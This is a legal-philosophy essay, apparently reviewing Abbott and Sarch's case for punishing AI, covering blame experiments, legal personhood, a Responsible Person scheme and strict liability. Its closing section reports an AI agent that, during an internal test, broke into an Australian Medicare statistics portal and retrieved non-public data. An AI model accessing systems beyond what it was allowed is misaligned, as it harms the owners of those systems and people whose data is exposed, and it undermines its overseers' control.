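Abbott and Sarch also consider the victims. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan has argued that taking revenge on a robot may be necessary to satisfy the people it has harmed. Some scholars make a related argument about companies, that the law loses legitimacy if it ignores what the public regards as blameworthy. This argument might be stronger for AI, because designers often make robots seem human.

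Abbott and Sarch weigh this against their warning about popular revenge, citing the philosopher David Lewis, who granted that giving in to an unjust demand for blood might still be prudent. They add that cruelty towards humanlike machines could affect how people treat one another.

Experiments can test whether the public blames AI as it blames companies. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about "Jarvis", who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to take its own decisions, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the weather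 made many people ill or washed the danger away. Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and what Jarvis knew, wanted and intended.

Participants' blame depended most on what Jarvis knew. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size for knowledge was 0.219, compared with only 0.038 for the type of agent. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and they judged the action about equally wrong whichever agent did it. They were also as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the human did, even when they could say instead that it "had information".

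When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They also blamed it less than the robot whose pollution had done no harm, although this difference was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution, and only narrowly (p = 0.047). Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm is real, people look past the machine for a human who is truly responsible. If they are right, companies and AI are least alike in the cases that reach a criminal court. One story about fertiliser is weak evidence for that conclusion, but the result does count against assuming that the public would blame an AI in the same way as a company.

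Blaming an AI also differs from wanting to punish it. Ungless and colleagues describe research by Gabriel Lima and others in which participants wanted to punish AI but were largely unwilling to grant it assets or independence, which the researchers considered necessary for punishing it. The participants doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and saw it mainly as a way to reform the system. In an older experiment, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the reward of a computer program that had cheated them, and later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

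Ungless and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether people would count deletion, reassignment or the loss of virtual assets as punishment, whether they would still want to punish AI on reflection, and whether they treat robots and disembodied software alike. Researchers also do not know whether blaming an AI reduces the blame that falls on its developers, or whether punishing AI leads people to see it as more human. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response leaves victims feeling that nobody has answered for the harm. That could happen if a court convicts the developer instead of the AI, or if it has a program deleted and the victims do not care.

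### Where the punishment lands

A corporate fine hurts shareholders by reducing the value of their shares, and it may hurt customers and staff if the company raises prices or lays people off. Most of these people did nothing wrong. One reply to this spillover objection is that they are not being punished, since the court is not penalising them for an offence they committed. Abbott and Sarch find that unsatisfying, because the state should not knowingly harm bystanders, whether or not the harm is called punishment. They prefer to reply that spillover is a problem for all punishment, as when a convicted parent's imprisonment harms their children, and that the answer is to design sentences better. The legal scholar Will Thomas, for instance, would fund corporate fines partly by clawing back incentive pay from managers who contributed to the crime.

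That remedy depends on the company having managers and paying them. An AI has no members a court could penalize instead, and no assets unless the law provides for them. Destroying it mainly hurts its owner, and Mulligan notes that the loss could be grossly disproportionate if the robot was unique or very expensive. Abbott and Sarch suggest reprogramming the system instead, or requiring a fund or a financially responsible party before anyone may operate it. But if the owner has to pay into the fund, the owner bears most of any fine on the AI.

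They also suggest that spillover may matter less in Hard AI Crime, where there may be little connection between punishing the AI and harming innocent people. This is hard to reconcile with their case for deterrence, which relies on owners and developers losing something when a court punishes their system. In the Harvard example, the owners and developers took reasonable care, so any loss that might deter others would fall on innocent people. Shareholders are in a similar position, although a company's crime usually involves at least one guilty employee. A narrower sentence, such as reprogramming, would reduce both the unfairness and the deterrent effect.

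### Punishing something that feels nothing

Under Hart's definition, punishment must involve pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". An AI without experiences finds nothing unpleasant, but Abbott and Sarch stress that the consequences need only "normally" be considered so. For example, the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to be convicted and imprisoned to further his political agenda, yet prison was still a punishment for him. A punishment may only need to set back the offender's interests, whether or not the offender minds.

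This raises the question of whether an AI has interests. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that things can go well or badly for a plant or an animal according to the functions that belong to its form of life. Abbott and Sarch think an AI might have interests in this thin sense, because it too has functions and needs to stay in working order. Joel Feinberg denied that plants have interests, because he thought interests presuppose desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary awareness. Abbott and Sarch do not decide between the two views.

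Foot's account oddly implies that if a court punished the Harvard shopper by ordering engineers to correct it so that it bought only safe supplies, the punishment would benefit the shopper, because it would work better than before. The account also risks implying that any machine that can break down has interests. Abbott and Sarch say elsewhere that AI has no interests or well-being, so they think it is not unfair to the AI to punish it more than it deserves. They could keep both claims by saying that thin interests make punishment possible without giving the AI any claim to justice, but they would need to explain why.

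*Zombies Incorporated*, an article on the moral status of companies, offers a way to hold an entity responsible without settling what is good for it. It argues that companies probably have no experiences and only mimic real agents, but that people still have instrumental reasons to praise and blame them, partly because this may help companies behave better. The same could be true of AI, in which case the argument for punishing it would depend on the practical benefits, which are uncertain.

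Abbott and Sarch's fallback is to convict an AI without punishing it. Even if nothing a court does to an AI can count as punishment, the AI may have broken a prohibition in a way that the law can treat as culpable, and a court could recognize this by convicting it. The court might then sentence owners or users who had agreed to answer for the system, an idea that Abbott and Sarch develop into their Responsible Person. They compare this to a company's sentence, which the law distributes among the people who make up the company. But owners and users are not part of an AI, so only their earlier agreement could justify sentencing them. If nobody bears a sentence, the conviction would lose most of its deterrent effect and may not satisfy the victims.

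As a last resort, they suggest that describing the AI's treatment as punishment could have good consequences even if the idea is confused. They recognise that this would depart from existing principles of criminal law.

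## Legal personhood for AI and the alternative Abbott and Sarch prefer

A prosecutor could charge an AI with a crime only if the law recognised it as a legal person, because only a legal person can be a defendant. The law gives companies that status but not AI systems. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives this as the reason why nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system there. A court therefore could not try the Harvard shopper, even if it was sure that the shopper had acted with purpose.

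Abbott and Sarch count legal personhood for AI among the radical legal changes that punishing AI would require. But they also think this personhood could involve much less than the word "person" suggests.

### Duties without rights

Lawyers often describe legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, and different persons hold different bundles. Children have fewer rights and duties than adults. Companies can own property, make contracts, run up debts, sue and commit crimes, but they cannot marry or hold public office. The Law Commission also mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand that have a form of legal personhood. Giving AI all the rights and duties of a human would clearly be wrong. If AI systems could vote, for example, anyone could win an election by creating enough of them. Abbott and Sarch suggest that an AI could have only obligations, so that a court could convict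 it even though it had no rights.

A legal status that gave an AI duties but no rights would be hard to maintain in a courtroom. Someone has to answer the charge, instruct a lawyer and challenge the prosecution's experts, and if the AI had no right to a defence, nobody would test the case against it. The law could give that right to the owner, but the owner would then start to look like the real defendant. Fines raise a similar difficulty, since an AI can pay one only if it can own property. A duties-only status therefore fits penalties such as censure, deactivation or reprogramming better than it fits fines, the usual punishment for companies.

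To show how limited corporate rights are, Abbott and Sarch mistakenly state that companies receive no protection under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court has treated companies as persons protected by that clause since the 1880s. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Company v. Ward* (1985), it relied on the clause to rule in favour of out-of-state insurers that Alabama taxed more heavily than local ones. The 1906 decision that Abbott and Sarch quote in support concerns the amendment's protection of "liberty", which is in a different clause.

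The correction doesn't rule out a duties-only status, because one kind of legal person can still have fewer rights than another, but it makes such a status look less secure. Companies gained equal protection because judges read "person" in the Constitution as including them, not because a legislature granted it. A statute that made AI systems persons for the purposes of criminal law would encourage lawyers to make the same argument for AI, whatever rights the statute granted or denied.

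### Rights creep

Abbott and Sarch call this danger "rights creep", the tendency for rights to multiply over time, and they use companies as a cautionary example. They cite Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Louis K. Liggett Company v. Lee* (1933), a case about a Florida tax on chain stores. Brandeis feared that companies with too many rights could come to dominate the state. The majority struck down part of the tax as arbitrary under the Fourteenth Amendment, so a company benefited from the protection that Abbott and Sarch say companies lack. Abbott and Sarch think later decisions confirmed Brandeis's fear. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) held that the government may not restrict companies' independent spending on political speech, and *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014) allowed a for-profit company to claim a religious exemption.

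These cases show that corporate rights grew, but not that criminal liability caused the growth. Companies could already own property and make contracts, and had equal protection, when the Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction in 1909. Abbott and Sarch, by contrast, are worried about imposing criminal liability on an entity that starts with no rights.

The reasoning in *Hobby Lobby* also applies poorly to AI. The Court said that extending rights to a company protects the people who own and run it. An AI has no members whose rights a court could protect in this way. Its owner or developer might well object that restricting the system restricts their own speech or property, but they can already make that objection without the AI being a legal person.

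Courts have also long withheld some rights from companies. The Supreme Court has refused them the privilege against self-incrimination since 1906, although prosecutors have been convicting them throughout that time. The philosopher Amy Sepinwall defends punishing companies while denying them some rights in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* (2015), and this arrangement does not seem unstable in principle. Rights creep is a real risk for AI, but the history of companies is weaker evidence for it than Abbott and Sarch suggest. A more likely cause would be a growing belief that some AI systems are conscious and have interests. If that belief were correct, new rights would be justified and would not count as rights creep.

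### The cost of treating AI as human

Abbott and Sarch also worry that personhood would encourage people to see AI as more human than it is. People who see a system this way expect it to follow social norms and overestimate what it can do, which is dangerous when they depend on it. Vulnerable users may become easier to manipulate. Some people might attack or vandalise machines they came to resent, and others might feel anxious about their own standing in a society that gave machines a similar legal status.

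For the first of these effects, they cite research on how people respond to humanlike robots, not on what happens when the law changes a robot's status. It is plausible that a conviction would add much to the effect of a friendly voice and a human name, but this is a guess. Legal personhood has not obviously led people to think of companies or rivers as human, though AI may be different because many AI systems hold conversations.

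### Where personhood stands now

A 2017 report by the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots to deal with civil liability. More than 150 experts replied in an open letter that legal personhood for robots was inappropriate on any model, and the Law Commission reports that no further steps followed. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting personhood to AI, animals and natural features. A prosecutor in either state could not charge an AI under state law, even if it met Abbott and Sarch's tests for a guilty mind.

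The Law Commission makes no proposal. It calls personhood a "potentially radical" option and doubts that any current system is advanced enough to warrant it, but expects the question to come up more often as the technology improves. It says personhood could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities, and perhaps give the systems a reason to behave safely. It also says that developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and that letting an AI hold the funds it would need to be meaningfully accountable would be complicated.

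The arguments about innovation and shields describe the same effect. A developer who no longer has to answer for a system can take more risks with it, and whether that is good depends on the risks. Company law deals with this by attaching conditions to limited liability. An English company has to register, name its directors and the people who control it, and file accounts every year. The Law Commission thinks AI systems with owners would probably need similar requirements. Setting those up would take much more work than passing a statute that only allowed prosecutors to charge AI systems.

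### The Responsible Person

Abbott and Sarch would rather extend the criminal law that applies to people. They suggest an "AI Abuse Act", analogous to the American statute on computer hacking, that would criminalise malicious or reckless uses of AI and perhaps also failures to design, test, train or monitor it responsibly. Because offences like these still require a culpable individual, they may do little about Hard AI Crime. Abbott and Sarch therefore also propose that every AI system should have a Responsible Person, someone the law designates in advance to answer for it.

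This person could be designated through a public register. Anyone who created or used an AI capable of causing harm would have to register a Responsible Person, and failing to do so would be an offence, like driving without a licence. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which systems might cause unforeseeable harm, so the register might have to include all of them, and the burden could outweigh the benefit.

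Abbott and Sarch therefore lean towards a default rule. For a commercial product, the Responsible Person would be the manufacturer or supplier. For anything else, it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify the developer. If one AI created another, the owner of the first could be responsible for the second. The parties could agree on someone else beforehand, although suppliers of commercial products should not be able to shift the role onto consumers. The Responsible Person could also be a company. Where a company owns the system and names an individual, that individual would have to be an executive, so that the company could not make a junior employee take the blame.

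The Responsible Person would have statutory duties of supervision and care over the system, and breaching them negligently or recklessly would be a crime. The scheme could also work in civil law alone, with victims or a regulator suing the Responsible Person for failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability would also be an option there, and Abbott and Sarch find it less troubling in civil cases than in criminal ones.

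How much this would achieve depends on what the duties require. If the law required only reasonable care, the supplier of the Harvard shopper would be acquitted because it took reasonable care. If the statute instead required someone to review unusual orders before the program sent them, a supplier that skipped the review could be convicted even though it had no reason to expect radioactive material. That result seems sensible, but it relies on a human fault that did not exist until the statute created the duty. If the supplier had carried out every duty and the students had died anyway, it could be convicted only under strict liability.

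### Strict liability and its precedents

Abbott and Sarch consider making the Responsible Person strictly liable, particularly if the penalty is only a fine, but they have "serious reservations". They would keep strict liability as a last resort for unusually dangerous activities. They doubt that using AI qualifies, since it would often be unreasonable not to use a system that is safer than a person. They also observed that no high-profile Hard AI Crimes had yet occurred.

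Abbott and Sarch could defend strict liability by saying that the Responsible Person accepted the role and owes the public a special assurance of safety. This defence works better for a register, where people accept the role by signing, than for their preferred default rule. Under that rule, the user of an abandoned open-source program becomes responsible only because nobody can find its developer, without ever having accepted the role.

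Abbott and Sarch cite as a precedent the executives who must certify their company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and describe them as strictly liable for false statements. This overstates their criminal liability, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 punishes an executive who certifies a report *knowing* that it does not meet the legal requirements. The certification rules are a good precedent for making a named senior person answerable, but not for convicting that person without fault.

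*United States v. Park* (1975) is a closer match. Rodents had contaminated food in a supermarket chain's warehouse, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the chain's president, who had left the cleaning to subordinates. His authority to prevent or correct the problem was enough to make him liable. But Park could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. A Responsible Person is in that position when their system does something nobody could have foreseen.

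Abbott and Sarch suggest a compensation fund for victims whom neither criminal nor civil liability would help. Owners, developers or users would pay a tax into it, perhaps only for certain kinds of AI. The model is the American vaccine injury programme, which uses a tax on each vaccine to compensate injured people whether or not anyone was at fault. Such a fund would be more likely than a prosecution to compensate the Harvard students' families. But it would not condemn anyone, and it would do less to encourage care unless the tax were higher for riskier systems.

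### From the company's place to the employee's

None of these measures relies on the comparison with companies that takes up much of the article. Abbott and Sarch acknowledge that at a trial under their scheme "an AI would not be treated like a corporation". A court trying a Responsible Person would ask whether that person had supervised the system properly, and would not need to decide whether the AI was guilty of anything. The behavioural tests for an AI's purpose and knowledge might help explain what happened, but no conviction would depend on them.

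Another option would keep more of the corporate model. The law could hold a company liable for what its AI does, as American law holds it liable for what an employee does. The AI would then be comparable to an employee rather than to a company. It would not need legal personhood, because the defendant would be an existing company with assets.

In an example from the Law Commission, a company leaves all its communications with investors to an autonomous AI, which learns that false statements sell more investments. Nobody at the company checks the messages. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements is an offence under the Financial Services Act 2012, but if no employee knew about them or saw the risk, a court may have no state of mind to attribute to the company. The UK's 2026 reform does not obviously help, because it depends on an offence by a senior manager. Under an employee rule,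 a court could ask whether the AI had treated the statements as false and, if so, count that as the company's knowledge.

This again requires deciding what an AI knows, which would take a lot of expert evidence. It would also convict a company that had done everything it reasonably could. American companies already face that risk when employees disobey express orders, but in those cases somebody at the company is guilty. If nobody is guilty, fining the company comes close to the strict criminal liability that Abbott and Sarch distrust. Their scheme is fairer to careful companies, but it leaves more harm unpunished.

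### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

One of Abbott and Sarch's reasons in 2019 for not going as far as strict liability was that there had been no prominent Hard AI Crimes. An incident in June 2026 raises the question of whether this is still true. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research spending on medicines in Australia, and the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models and retrieved some data that was not public. According to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), the portal was separate from the systems that hold medical records, and the government has found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.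 OpenAI says it discovered the breach 54 days later. It took another month to email the agency responsible.

OpenAI said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company later apologised and announced an Australian task force. Whether anyone is criminally liable remains unsettled. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh called the company's security "woeful" and said Australia ought to prosecute it. The lawyer Blaine Hattie could not say whether anyone had committed an offence. The most obvious charge was unauthorised access to restricted data, but Hattie noted that the law cannot attribute intent or knowledge to an agent with no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person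 or company was at fault, which would be very difficult if the operator had neither directed nor foreseen what the agent did.

On 10 November reporters asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). No prosecution of the company or its staff appears to have been announced by the start of December.

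The breach may not be a Hard AI Crime, because nobody has established that the people behind the agent were free of criminal fault. If Walsh is right, they were seriously careless, but the existing offence requires intention or knowledge. That would be a gap in the law on people and companies, and Abbott and Sarch wanted to fill such gaps with new negligence offences.

Naming a Responsible Person would not have helped much either, because OpenAI developed, owned and was using the agent and would therefore have been responsible under any version of the default rule. But OpenAI may not have violated any duty enforced by criminal law. In Australia, a government review after the breach suggested creating such a duty through a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. ABC News'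 *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the government also plans a safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties on AI companies. Neither measure would put an AI on trial, and both are close to what Abbott and Sarch recommended.

The breach weakens Abbott and Sarch's argument about scale. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties about harmful activity by its models, so this was not an isolated accident, even if none of the cases turns out to be a Hard AI Crime. The breach also suggests that Abbott and Sarch framed the question of danger too broadly. Using AI may not be unusually dangerous in general, but running an agent without its normal safeguards and with access to other people's computers plausibly is. A legislature could make companies strictly liable for such testing and still apply the ordinary rules of care to shopping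 programs and self-driving cars.
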